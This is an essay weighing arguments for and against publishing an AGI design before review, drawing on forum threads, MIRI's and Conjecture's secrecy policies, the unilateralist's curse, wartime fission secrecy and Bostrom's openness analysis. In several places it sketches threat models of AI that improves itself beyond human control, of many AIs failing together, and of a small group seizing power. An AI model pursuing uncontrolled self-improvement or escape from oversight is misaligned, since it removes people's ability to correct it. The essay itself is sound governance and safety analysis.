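# Publishing a design for artificial general intelligence without peer review: the arguments, and how unreviewed capability claims are tested

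## What publishing an AGI design means, and what it bypasses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a capable human. An AGI design describes how to build such a system, and can be anything from a sketch of components to running code. Anyone who writes one can put it online the same day, before any expert has judged whether it would work or is safe to spread. Some people would withhold the design, some would publish it openly, and others would release it in stages.

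A programmer posed the dilemma in a question titled *Shall we bite the apple?* on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI risk write. He asks readers to suppose that he has found a method, small enough for a short program, that would rewrite and improve itself until it became an AGI. In this scenario, he has tested each component separately, and each did what he expected. He only has to translate them into a faster language, join them and start the program, but he cannot promise that anyone could stop it afterwards. He says the governments and companies he approached never answered. He calls all of this hypothetical, though in the replies he says he is a few months from completion.

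He reasons that if 34 years of programming and an unfinished mathematics degree have led him to a dead end, he should publish, because somebody will prove him wrong and he can do something else with his life. But he should not publish if he is right and nobody believes him, because some programmers who dismiss the risk will build the design out of curiosity.

Both halves of this are reasonable, but he can use either only if he knows which case he is in, and he can't tell that from the evidence he has. His component tests would give much the same results in both cases, since an experienced programmer with a hopeless overall plan still writes parts that work. If, for illustration, a working design always passes such tests and a failing one passes them nine times in ten, then passing multiplies the odds that the design works by about 1.1, which raises a starting chance of one in 10,000 to about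 one in 9,000. The governments' silence is no better as evidence, because officials would ignore both a crank and an unknown genius.

Only running the assembled program would distinguish the two cases, and he is afraid to run it. One commenter advised him to use a computer with no network connection and to show any sign of self-improvement to someone versed in AI safety before connecting it to anything. He answered that an isolated machine would lack the computing power and that isolation would not contain an AGI anyway. In another reply, he was told that his design most likely does not work, and that if it does, human life will probably end. The question is hard because there is reason to publish if the design does not work, as is likelier, but publishing is unacceptable if it does.

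### What would count as AGI

Such a claim can also be true under one definition of AGI and false under another. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires a system to match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and measures this with ten equally weighted components, based on the test batteries psychologists use on people. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can. The AI researcher François Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system picks up new skills. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects all three as inconsistent, partly by arguing that human cognition is itself not general.

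*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades definitions as tools for judging claims, notes that the ten-component test excludes autonomous agency without stating this as a position. A system could therefore earn full marks without ever acting unprompted. This matters for the forum question because the forum author's program would rewrite itself from the first minute and could be alarming long before it matched an adult in all ten areas. All of these definitions also apply to existing systems, so a design on paper has no score, and its author can only predict what a system built from it would score.

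### How much a design contains

How far a reader could get towards building the system depends on how much the author has written down. The levels are roughly as follows.

| Level of detail | What the author gives away | What a reader could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | A principle in a sentence or two | Choose a direction for research; only a strong team could work out the rest |
| Architecture | The components, and how information passes between them | Judge whether the parts fit together, and look for methods to fill each one |
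| Algorithm | The exact procedure: equations, update rules, order of steps | Write a working program, given skill and time |
| Code | The program itself | Run it or alter it the same day, though a system that learns still needs data and computing power |
| Trained weights | The numbers a network has learned in training | Use the finished system without paying for the training |

An AI system can be published as an idea, an architecture, an algorithm or a set of trained weights. The idea behind the transformer, the network design used in most large language models, fits in a line: let the network learn which other words matter for each word. A diagram can show its architecture, and a few pages of equations can describe the algorithm well enough for competent engineers to write their own version. The trained weights of a large model can cost many millions of dollars to produce and almost nothing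 to copy. AGI designs have been published at several of these levels. Yann LeCun's 2022 design paper mostly describes an architecture, while Ben Goertzel has publicly released both designs and code.

In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) observed that few researchers always publish fully runnable systems, and that papers often lack the models, data and source code needed for straightforward replication. That observation is seven years old, but their division of the choice into what to release, when, and to whom still holds. They add that the danger also depends on the skills and resources a reader needs to use the result.

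The forum author's program would be an odd case by that measure. If the method really is small and self-improving, the code would replace the costly training that other systems need, and a reader would need only the computing power to run it. He also considers stopping one level short and publishing the procedure without the program, as "a gift to humanity", but that would deter only readers who cannot code.

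### A blueprint with its own licence

Some authors try to publish a design while keeping control of it. Van Derven (2025), in *Responsible Disclosure, Ethical Oversight, and Research Documentation*, describes a 424-page AGI blueprint that he wrote as a private citizen and released himself. He states that no code, simulation or working model exists. In April 2025 he emailed the blueprint to DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency), other US agencies and leading researchers. By his account, one researcher thanked him and nobody else replied. In May he uploaded it to Zenodo, SSRN, GitHub and several other sites.

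The blueprint carries a licence modelled on the Responsible AI Licenses, which permit use of an AI work except for listed purposes. Van Derven allows education, alignment research and healthcare. He forbids weapons, oppressive surveillance and any agent with unrestricted self-propagation, and adds an "export restriction" against embargoed nations.

These terms tell an honest reader what the author wants, but they cannot make the information private again. A licence works through the threat of a lawsuit, so it comes into play only after the misuse, and only if the author can identify the culprit and a court can reach them. Copyright, on which such licences generally rest, covers the text and diagrams but not the method, so a reader who understands the blueprint can write a new program from it without copying anything. Copies of the blueprint itself can also spread. Van Derven's page lists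 the public uploads of May 2025, but further down states that no public copies exist beyond a few controlled links. He may well have deleted the earlier uploads, but he cannot know who downloaded them first. One of the remaining links leads to IPFS, a storage network in which any number of computers can hold the same file.

Authors who use the ordinary academic channel face the same limit. On arXiv, the main repository for AI papers, authors cannot revoke the licence they choose, and the site keeps a permanent record of every version. Authors and moderators had withdrawn more than 14,000 papers there by September 2024, but withdrawal only serves as a warning and cannot make readers forget what they have already read.

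### How AI research reaches the public

Van Derven followed common practice by posting before review. Most AI research first appears as a preprint, a paper made public before or without peer review. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described this in 2018 as routine among AI researchers, and CERN Courier (2026) calls arXiv the long-standing main channel for papers before peer review in computer science, physics and mathematics.

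arXiv does check what it posts, though lightly. A newcomer to a subject area needs an endorsement from an established author in the field, who does not have to read the paper closely or verify it. A volunteer moderator then looks it over. Licia Verde, who chairs arXiv's Science Advisory Council, told Physics Today that some 300 volunteers make sure a submission is something "an editor of a journal would send to a referee". Ralph Wijers, an astronomer who used to moderate high-energy astrophysics, told the magazine that he spent about 30 seconds on each paper. Computer science moderators may take longer, but they have little slack. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports 40,363 submissions in September 2026, twice the figure of two years earlier, which comes to roughly 135 papers per volunteer in a month.

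arXiv has tightened its rules in response. It now limits each author to two new submissions a month, and it can suspend for a year anyone who submits unchecked output from a language model. These rules catch carelessness and bulk. They do not test whether a machine described in a paper would work, and arXiv itself tells submitters that moderation is not peer review.

arXiv may not accept an AGI design that has no experiments. The Decoder reported that arXiv's computer science section accepts position papers and review articles only after a journal or conference has accepted them, while regular research papers are handled as before. A moderator could easily see such a design as a position paper, or as a research proposal, which arXiv may also decline. The author can still post it on a personal website.

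Most AI papers next go through conference review, which is a much closer reading. At NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, expert reviewers read an anonymous version and judge its quality, clarity, significance and originality. The NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines include a category, "Concept & Feasibility", for highly novel ideas too large to validate in a single paper. An AGI design would seem to belong there. Claims in this category still need strong support, however, and the forum author's separate component tests would hardly provide it. Journal review is similar but slower. An editor screens the manuscript, sends it to a few referees and may ask for several rounds of revision. Conference and journal reviewers mostly read the work and seldom rerun it, which limits what their approval can establish.

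Companies often skip both. A laboratory that announces a system in its own technical report decides what the report includes, and outsiders check the claims beforehand only if the laboratory invites them. Nobody checks a blog or forum post until readers choose to. The LessWrong author got sensible replies, but he had not shown the commenters a design, so they could judge only his description of himself.

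### The truth check and the hazard check

All of these routes raise two separate questions: whether the design would do what its author claims (a truth check), and whether spreading it is safe, given what people could do with it if it worked (a hazard check). A paper that passes one check can still fail the other.

"Information hazard", the standard term for what a hazard check looks for, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines it as a risk that arises from spreading true information, or from the prospect of its spreading, because the information may cause harm or help someone cause it. Writers on forums shorten the term to "infohazard". Bostrom leaves aside harm from false information, so a design that could never work is not, as a whole, an information hazard, though it may contain a sound component that somebody else can use. He calls a blueprint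 for a thermonuclear weapon a data hazard. He also describes idea hazards, where the general idea is enough to cause harm because a well-prepared developer can fill in the details. An AGI design could be either, depending on how much its author has written down and who reads it.

Calling a design an information hazard does not settle whether to publish it. Bostrom says he is not weighing the harms of information against its benefits, and the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, warns in its entry on the term that excessive controls on information have their own dangers.

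Peer reviewers mainly check whether a paper's claims are true. NeurIPS does more than most venues to check whether a paper could cause harm. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes a second round of review, mainly for papers that the main reviewers have flagged. Ethics reviewers comment on risks and recommend mitigations, but the main program committee alone decides on acceptance, and it rejects papers on ethical grounds only in rare cases of gross violation.

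The two checks can also place conflicting demands on an author. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) tells authors to consider whether people could use their technology to injure or kill, and to put safeguards on models with a high risk of misuse. The same code of ethics requires enough information to reproduce the results, which can mean code, data or model weights. These requirements don't conflict for most papers, but with a working AGI design, the material that would convince a reviewer checking whether the claims are true is the material a reviewer checking for hazards would most want to hold back.

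Timing further weakens the hazard check, because authors can post a design online before ethics reviewers see it. The main ethics review for the 2026 conference ran from July 6 to 20, and the conference's style file includes an option for preprints that authors post under their names. An ethics reviewer who found a dangerous design could ask the authors to revise it, but anyone who had already downloaded the preprint would still have the original.

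## The case for withholding a design

An ethics reviewer may not see a design until other people have downloaded it, so the author's decision whether to post it matters most. Some people who work on AI safety think the author should usually withhold the design. Some of their reasons support telling nobody at all, while others only support keeping it off the open internet.

### The asymmetry argument

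On LessWrong, someone drafting a post about an AGI architecture asked whether such posts are a hazard. He thought people could build the system with current technology in three to five years, though he admitted it might well not work. One commenter, who has specific ideas about what keeps current AI from becoming AGI and which research would get there, had already faced the same question and decided not to share them. The commenter reasoned that sharing the ideas would speed up AGI slightly if they are right and probably change nothing if they are wrong, "so it's all downside".

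The argument is attractive because an author can use it without knowing whether the design works. The programmer who asked *Shall we bite the apple?* could not tell. If publishing a working design would be harmful and publishing a failed one would be neutral, publishing is a bad bet whether the design has a one in ten chance of working or one in 10,000.

But keeping a wrong idea secret wastes people's time. Its author goes on working on it, perhaps for years, when an hour of criticism might have ended the project. Other people who have the same idea repeat the same failed work. In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter pointed out that people outside the leading laboratories easily overestimate how new their insights are, because they can't see how far others have got. If they are also too frightened to investigate those insights, they never discover the mistake and go on thinking they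 need to stay silent.

Publishing a correct design may also do some good. Safety researchers who knew which architecture was coming could start working out how to control it, which is why the questioner wanted to talk to them. The author therefore has to weigh the benefits of feedback and safety work against the harm, and the expected-value model discussed later is one way to do that.

An author can get feedback without publishing, though. Showing the design to one or two competent readers would catch most fatal errors and expose very little. This is a good argument for withholding, but it implies that telling no one is a mistake. The author also has to find a suitable reader. One participant in the thread warned that even a competent, well-meaning confidant may not be safe to trust, and the *Shall we bite the apple?* programmer says nobody he approached in government or industry answered.

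A much broader appeal on the same forum is for people to stop publishing AI research altogether, including safety research. Its author divides the field into capabilities (making AI able to do more) and alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend), and argues that the outcome depends on which is solved first. On this view, almost any insight into AI helps both, but publication mostly helps capabilities because far more people work on that side. Even repeating a public idea can do harm by drawing attention to it. The author knows of no infrastructure for sharing such work privately and suggests that researchers keep it to themselves.

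One reply estimated what secrecy would gain and lose. More than ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety, so if the two groups are equally able, moving every safety researcher to capabilities would speed that work up by less than 10%. If ending publication slowed safety research by 50%, secrecy would do more harm than good unless safety papers help capabilities far more than papers written to advance them. The person who made the appeal thought this had happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that helped OpenAI turn text predictors into a popular product. The person who replied doubted the example.

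This defence of openness does not cover an AGI design, which is capabilities work by definition. Another critic of the appeal thought that leaking an idea without evidence does little harm, because such ideas rarely persuade anyone. But even this critic would want an author to reconsider before publishing a training improvement that has worked in small experiments. The two sides therefore nearly agree about tested methods. They disagree about untested ideas, which include most of the AGI designs that people post.

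### MIRI's closed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment, adopted an organisation-wide policy of withholding, which it called "nondisclosed-by-default" research. Its executive director, Nate Soares (2018), explained in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that most results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

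Soares argued for withholding partly because publishing could be dangerous. MIRI's researchers wanted to clear up basic confusions about what it means to aim a powerful AI at a goal, and he thought nobody could predict what else a clearer understanding would make possible. He compared two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic gives an upper and a lower bound for each result, which makes calculations more trustworthy but never faster, so its discoverer could safely share it with everyone. Probability theory was central to how researchers arrived at neural networks that can recognise a cat in a photograph, though the theory cannot do this itself. An insight about alignment could resemble either one, and it can take years to learn which, so Soares favoured long delays before publishing.

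His other reasons concerned productivity. Researchers who expected to publish had been avoiding ideas whose dangers they had not yet thought through, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Explaining unfinished work to outsiders took time and helped them little. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with laboratory notes on electromagnetism, and Soares thought most scientists could reasonably have waited until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations.

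These productivity reasons give little support for withholding a finished design, because its author has already done the thinking that secrecy was meant to protect. The argument from danger still applies, and more strongly than it did at MIRI, because the author doesn't have to guess whether a working AGI design would advance capabilities.

Soares acknowledged that the policy had drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, get fewer comments from outside researchers and give those researchers less help. Donors would struggle to judge work they could not see, and other people might waste effort rediscovering withheld results. He expected most of these drawbacks to be substantial, but predicted that the policy would still speed up MIRI's research significantly.

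That prediction looks poor in hindsight. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, Soares wrote that the non-public project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known researcher, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work, partly because it was moving too slowly. He did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was flawed. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI recalled this verdict and added that policy and communications would probably take priority over research from then on.

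Secrecy made the failure hard to learn from, though it may not have caused it, since ambitious research often fails in the open too. Outside researchers could not help Soares choose between his three explanations, and people starting out on similar ideas cannot look up what MIRI tried. Outsiders also cannot check whether the withheld results were dangerous. MIRI had once worried that logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, might be dangerous too, and carefully checked that it was safe before releasing it, but Soares himself says that practising machine-learning researchers don't use it.

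### Conjecture's access lists

Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, went further than MIRI and published its rules for staff. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers only information that could speed up AGI, such as code that trains neural networks faster and the techniques and theories behind that code. This includes the fact that Conjecture is interested in a technique somebody else has already published, because revealing that interest would draw attention to the technique.

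| Level | Who may know | What it takes to open it up further |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals named on a written list | Every project member and the infohazard coordinator must agree to make it private |
| Private | Named groups, such as another safety organisation | Every project member must agree to make it public, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must approve |
| Public | Anyone | Nothing, but staff should assume that they cannot take it back |

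When a project begins, its leader meets the infohazard coordinator, who has access to every secret and private project. At Conjecture, the coordinator was Connor Leahy, the chief executive. They discuss what the project covers, where the information already exists in writing, who knows about it and who should. Then they choose a secrecy level. For anything secret or private, they write an access document listing the people or groups who may know and the details they may share more widely, and they move existing files into a folder with matching permissions. Anyone can ask to start a project as secret, and the coordinator must justify a refusal.

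At Conjecture, a person who wants to share a secret with someone new first raises it with the project leader, then tells everyone else on the list of people who know it, who may object. The coordinator settles any objection and can veto the addition even if everyone else agrees. Conjecture fires anyone who leaks a secret on purpose, including senior leaders, but is more lenient about accidental leaks.

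Conjecture justifies the short lists with a calculation. If each person keeps all the company's secrets with probability *q*, independently of the others, then *n* people all keep them with probability *qⁿ*. For 30 people, that probability is 74% if each is 99% reliable, 21% at 95% and 4% at 90%. At 95% reliability, cutting the list to five people raises it from 21% to 77%. For a 90% chance that all 30 stay silent, each would have to be about 99.65% reliable.

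The reliabilities are illustrative, not measured. Colleagues share habits and software, so they tend to be careful or careless together. A company is therefore somewhat more likely to avoid leaks than the formula gives, though adding a person still never makes a secret safer.

Discussing work openly may well make the research better, and Conjecture admits this. It writes in its notes that asking many people about your work helps a lot, and that 99% of ideas are useful mainly as "brain food" for others. In one of its example scenarios, an employee is at an informal gathering of alignment researchers when someone describes an exciting idea close to a secret project. The employee may listen but may not discuss the project or related ideas, even if the two are unlikely to speak again. If Conjecture has already found that the idea fails, the other person will have to discover that alone.

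The policy also gives the coordinator a lot of power. He decides who is let in on a secret when its members disagree, and he alone judges whether a leak was intentional, although members can see his reasoning. If he is the suspect, the next person in line judges him. Outsiders cannot appeal decisions about projects they have never heard of. The main external check was a panel of trusted outsiders, but nobody had confirmed a place on it when Conjecture published the policy. The company was considering Yudkowsky and three other alignment researchers.

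Conjecture's website still carried the 2022 policy in 2026, but it is unclear whether the policy is still in force. Employees were to sign non-disclosure agreements containing the same rules, but the leaders who wrote the rules can change them. An outside author who entrusts a design to a company on these terms is therefore relying on whoever runs it at the time to keep the rules.

### The unilateralist's curse

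Conjecture's calculation is about people who break an agreement, but secrets can also get out when nobody has agreed to anything and everybody means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone, and each does so if they judge it to be good. The action then happens too often, because the decision falls to the most optimistic member. One of the paper's examples is *The Progressive*, an American magazine whose staff pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it. Until then, only four governments are thought to have had the secret, and each had chosen to keep it.

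In their model, everyone who holds the information estimates the value of publishing it, and each estimate equals the true value plus a random error. Suppose that publication would do harm, and that each holder has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it would do good. With *N* holders, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If ten careful people hold a dangerous design and each has a 5% chance of misjudging it and publishing, the chance that someone publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 50 holders it is about 92%.

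Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies. The holders can pool what they know, if they can find one another and talk without spreading the hazard. They can take a majority vote and abide by it. A holder who cannot contact the others can imagine that vote and act only if a majority would approve. A holder can also demand a larger expected benefit before acting, because if everyone else has held back, the one person who wants to publish has probably made the largest error. In one worked example, where a typical error is one unit, each of two holders should publish only if they estimate the benefit at more than 0.54 units. With four holders, the threshold rises to one unit.

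It is hard to know how many people have the same AGI design. If the author is the only one, the unilateralist's curse doesn't apply, and the author faces only the ordinary risk of being wrong. But ideas in AI tend to build on the same published work, so several people may have reached the same design. They could have stayed silent because they thought it too dangerous to post, or because they built it and it failed. The author would want to know either before posting, but can't learn it from their silence alone.

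Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise a serious objection to the whole approach: history might have gone worse if people had always deferred to their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most colleagues with his security clearance would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply, relies on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the mavericks who turned out right better than those who did damage. They add that earlier societies were so deferential that they may have benefited from a push towards independent action, whereas modern science already rewards people for going first.

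That seems a fair answer for science in general, and the historical record is an especially weak guide to AGI, where one irreversible mistake could outweigh a long run of useful leaks. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, which is explicitly not a rebuttal of the original paper, makes the narrower point that the full curse affects people who learn nothing from the behaviour of others. A holder who becomes more cautious after noticing that nobody else has acted escapes part of it.

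The same mathematics counts against secrecy when any one person can block a release, which Bostrom and colleagues treat as the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Conjecture's rule that every project member must agree before anything becomes public gives each member this veto. If ten members each have a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless and useful result, there is a 40% chance that it stays unpublished. A majority vote would guard against both wrongful release and wrongful secrecy.

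### The physicists who withheld fission research

Physicists tried to collectively withhold dangerous results in 1939 and 1940, and they partly succeeded. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs the episode from letters and interviews. The effort began with Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who had feared since the early 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. But the general idea was sound, and four years later Szilard learned that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them, which supplied a mechanism that could work. Withholding a design can therefore be worthwhile even if the design is wrong,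 because the idea behind it may be correct.

Uranium could sustain a chain reaction only if each split released enough neutrons. In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that he might later send a cable proposing that they withhold results. No cable had arrived by March, when Joliot's team published its finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Szilard and Enrico Fermi, at Columbia University, had found the same thing and asked the *Physical Review* to hold back their papers. On March 31 their ally Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Authors would still send papers to journals, to prove who was first, but the journals would delay printing them, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

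Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts, but Joliot refused. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, blames the refusal on a letter that an American journal had printed before everyone in the United States had joined the agreement. Weart found that Joliot also disliked secrecy on principle, doubted that everyone would comply and feared losing credit and funding to rivals. He and his colleagues also thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. In April they published an estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons, and scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments. One refusal was enough to defeat the agreement, as the unilateralist's curse would predict, and Smyth records that publication went on freely for about another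 year.

The second attempt at secrecy was more successful. By spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson had measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it absorbs very few, so a reactor could use it to slow neutrons down. Fermi thought it absurd to withhold the figure but did so when a senior colleague asked him to. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly, gave up on carbon and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen they never obtained enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. In summer 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. The committee cleared harmless papers for publication and sent sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the sensitive papers eventually, with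 their original dates, so that their authors would not lose credit.

Secrecy also did harm here. The British dismissed carbon too, so withholding the figure misled an ally as well as an enemy. Young physicists gave up publications they needed for their careers, and Szilard suggested compensating them. Two researchers at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium because they had not seen its connection to fission and nobody had told them to keep it secret.

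An AGI design would be much harder to contain than the physics papers were. Nearly all important American physics papers went through one editor's office, whereas someone with an AGI design can post it on a personal website. The physicists also had a common enemy. Ernest Lawrence, who led nuclear research at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. The physicists withheld mostly careful measurements and calculations by established scientists, while the author of an AGI design usually has only a prediction that it will work. Breit's committee had a few competent people read each paper and let the author keep a dated claim to it, neither of which an author gets by simply staying silent. Someone with an AGI design today has no obvious equivalent to send it to.

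## The case for publishing openly

Breit's committee worked because a few physicists could judge the papers and the rest of the field trusted them. People who favour open publication doubt that a small group could do the same for AI. They also argue that secrecy hides mistakes, that secrets get out anyway, and that an AGI only one company or government can build would give its owner too much power. Some of these arguments are much stronger for publishing safety research than for publishing an AGI design.

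### Mistakes that stay hidden

An author who keeps a design secret may never learn that it fails. Beren (2023), an AI researcher, at first accepted the alignment community's habit of keeping dangerous ideas secret, but turned against it after watching it in practice. He describes a similar problem in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*. Many times, people told him they had an idea that might substantially advance AI, and when he eventually heard it, it had been in the published literature for years, with mixed results.

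They had rarely searched that literature properly. Searching is tedious, and it seems pointless for an idea you have decided not to pursue. It can also mislead, because researchers seldom publish failures. An idea that looks untried may be one that several doctoral students tried and abandoned.

Beren also thinks secrecy rewards exaggeration. Someone who claims to have an idea too dangerous to share looks both clever and responsible, and nobody can check the claim. He would accept it only if the idea were new to the field and had no use for safety, and if there were strong evidence that it advances AI more than a typical NeurIPS paper does and has worked on real systems at scale. He adds that anyone who really has found a way to train models 100 times faster should generally keep quiet about it.

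Almost every posted AGI design would fail this test, so Beren's rule would allow publication. The rule works well for ordinary machine-learning tricks, which a researcher can try before deciding whether to publish, but poorly for the *Shall we bite the apple?* program, because its author is afraid to run the one experiment that could supply the evidence.

The best reply to Beren is that a couple of private readers could recognise an old idea just as well as the whole internet could. They might not be able to say whether a new idea works, since, as Beren says, that is often hard to tell without an experiment, but public readers would have the same problem unless one of them built the design.

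Outsiders may be especially useful for finding safety flaws. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom speculates that developers can deceive themselves about their AI's safety more easily than about its capability, because they get more objective feedback on capability, and that people with less invested in the project might correct this bias. He notes that outsiders who can study a system to make it safer can also make it more powerful.

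### Safety research needs newcomers

Beren's other main argument is that alignment is a cumulative science. He expects a solution to need a deep understanding of how neural networks learn and generalise, a lot of software for monitoring them, and regulation shared by several countries. A lone genius could not produce all that. It would take many people building on one another's work, which they can't do if they aren't allowed to see it.

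Defenders of secrecy often propose a circle of trusted insiders who see everything and give feedback. Beren thinks that requests would overwhelm these insiders and that most of the important insights will come from outside the circle, as in other sciences. Einstein was a patent clerk when he made his first great discoveries, and he could not have made them if physicists had shared their theories only among professors at a few elite universities. If only the machine-learning experts of 2012 had been allowed to read later research, most of the people who have since advanced the field would never have entered it. Researchers who make AI more capable already share freely, so Beren expects a secretive safety field to fall further behind them.

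Some sciences owe their central ideas to very few people. Claude Shannon worked out most of the main results of information theory himself, and alignment might be similar. A small circle could then be enough, but only if it happened to include the right person.

Bostrom makes a stronger objection. He expected safety researchers to share most of their work anyway, so a general move towards openness would mainly speed up everyone else and leave less time to prepare. MIRI and Conjecture have since weakened that premise by withholding much of their safety research. The objection still holds for an AGI design, because someone trying to build AGI can use all of it, while safety researchers can use it only to prepare for systems that resemble it.

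### Secrets that get out anyway

The LessWrong post *My Mental Model of Infohazards* makes an extreme case against secrecy. It argues that because people talk, the number of people who know a secret is stable only at zero, one or everyone. It also argues that nothing can be all that dangerous once everyone knows how it works, though it acknowledges that most people in alignment disagree.

Both claims are weak. By Conjecture's formula, two people who are each 99% reliable keep a secret with a probability of 98%. A secret can also be useful without lasting forever. Fermi's carbon measurement stayed secret long enough for German physicists to give up on carbon, and computer-security researchers often keep a software flaw quiet for about 90 days so that its maker can fix it. Bostrom imagines a developer whose AI is finished but needs six more months of work before anyone can control it. A secret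 that lasted a year would give that developer enough time. Nor does universal knowledge always make things safe. Bostrom describes a microorganism that is cheap to engineer and prohibitively expensive to defend against, and telling everyone how to make it would not help the defenders.

A milder version of the argument is much harder to dismiss. Bostrom says that if advanced AI is still far off, results published today will probably have spread widely by the time they matter, whatever any one author does. Withholding an early idea would then deprive its author of feedback and achieve very little. How much it achieves depends on how soon someone else would have the same idea. The argument gets weaker as AGI gets closer, and it doesn't support publishing a design that the author believes a competent team could build this year.

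### Power in a few hands

Many supporters of openness worry more about who would own an AGI than about what it might do. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) called it justifiable to fear concentrating the power to create AGI. Elon Musk gave this fear as a reason for founding OpenAI, saying that if everyone has AI powers, no small group can have an AI superpower.

Bostrom agrees that openness makes a monopoly less likely. But if everyone has the same algorithms, the remaining advantages are computing power and data, and the people who have the most of those are already rich or powerful. He points out that someone might still prefer that outcome to rule by whichever laboratory happened to make a breakthrough.

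Openness could even help a small group take control. Bostrom illustrates this with a model that he calls too simple to be realistic. In the model, an AI requires *k* separate ideas, and each researcher finds any given one at a rate of *r* per year. After *y* years, the probability of having found them all is (1 − *e*^(−*ry*))^*k* for a lone researcher and (1 − *e*^(−*rny*))^*k* for a group of *n*. If *ry* is 0.1 and five ideas are missing, a group of ten is about 13,000 times as likely as a lone researcher to find them all. If others have already published four of the five, the group is only about 6.6 times as likely to find the last one. Because there are many more small groups than large ones, a small group could well be the first to find the missing idea, and if computing power is plentiful, it might then be the only one with AGI.

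Musk hopes that if AGI did spread widely, many AIs would keep one another in check. Bostrom doubts that this would protect people. He observes that competition among early humans did not protect the other human species they displaced. AIs built from one published design might also share a flaw in their controls, so they could all fail together.

His greatest concern is the race to build artificial general intelligence. When several developers are nearly level, any that stops to finish its safety work or accepts a safeguard that makes its AI slower will fall behind. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that one of them will skip both.

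### What Bostrom concludes about each kind of openness

Bostrom thinks almost any openness is desirable in the near term, because it spreads existing methods sooner and makes them cheaper to use. Over the medium term, he thinks a laboratory that voluntarily publishes more of its basic research probably speeds up the field, but a rule forcing everyone to publish might slow it down by making research less profitable. He expects faster progress to do more good than harm over both periods, though he acknowledges dangers such as autonomous weapons and surveillance.

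His long-term conclusions are more divided.

| What a developer shares | Long-term effect | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Harmful if advanced AI is close, less so if it is far off | Rivals catch up, and the leader cannot afford to pause |
| Data | Much like science and code | Many data sets suit only one application, and some contain private information |
| Safety techniques | Good | Others can use and improve them, provided they reveal little else |
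| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Society can prepare, but competitors may race harder |
| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good | Rivals have less reason to fear losing, and projects with widely shared aims gain support |

How bad the harm looks also depends on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a strong reason to want a beneficial superintelligence soon, and may accept more risk to get it. Someone who gives future generations equal weight should care most about avoiding extinction. On this second view, Bostrom judges that a closer race does more harm than good, and he thinks its effects outweigh those of faster development alone.

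An AGI design is science or source code, so it belongs in the least favourable row. Bostrom's exception for early work covers a sketch that nobody could build for decades. He also suggests that a laboratory could publish now and stop when AGI gets close, but he acknowledges that this would undermine the argument about power, since a promise to share is worth little if the laboratory can withdraw it when it matters. Posting a complete design is a much firmer commitment because the design can't be taken back.

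### Goertzel's open designs

The longest-running attempt to develop AGI in public is Ben Goertzel's. In 2008, his company Novamente and the Singularity Institute paid to start OpenCog, an open-source AGI project based on Novamente's code. The Singularity Institute later became MIRI, but in 2018 it made secrecy its default.

By 2010, the Institute no longer considered OpenCog part of its work, and some of its followers were telling Goertzel that they hoped he would fail so that he didn't kill everyone. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) replied that he had never seen their argument set out clearly, so he reconstructed it as four claims. The first is that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. The second is that human values are so complex and fragile that an approximate copy could go badly wrong.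 The third is that once an AGI is clever enough, it will probably improve itself too fast for anyone to stop it. The fourth is that building an AGI without a provably safe design will probably be fatal.

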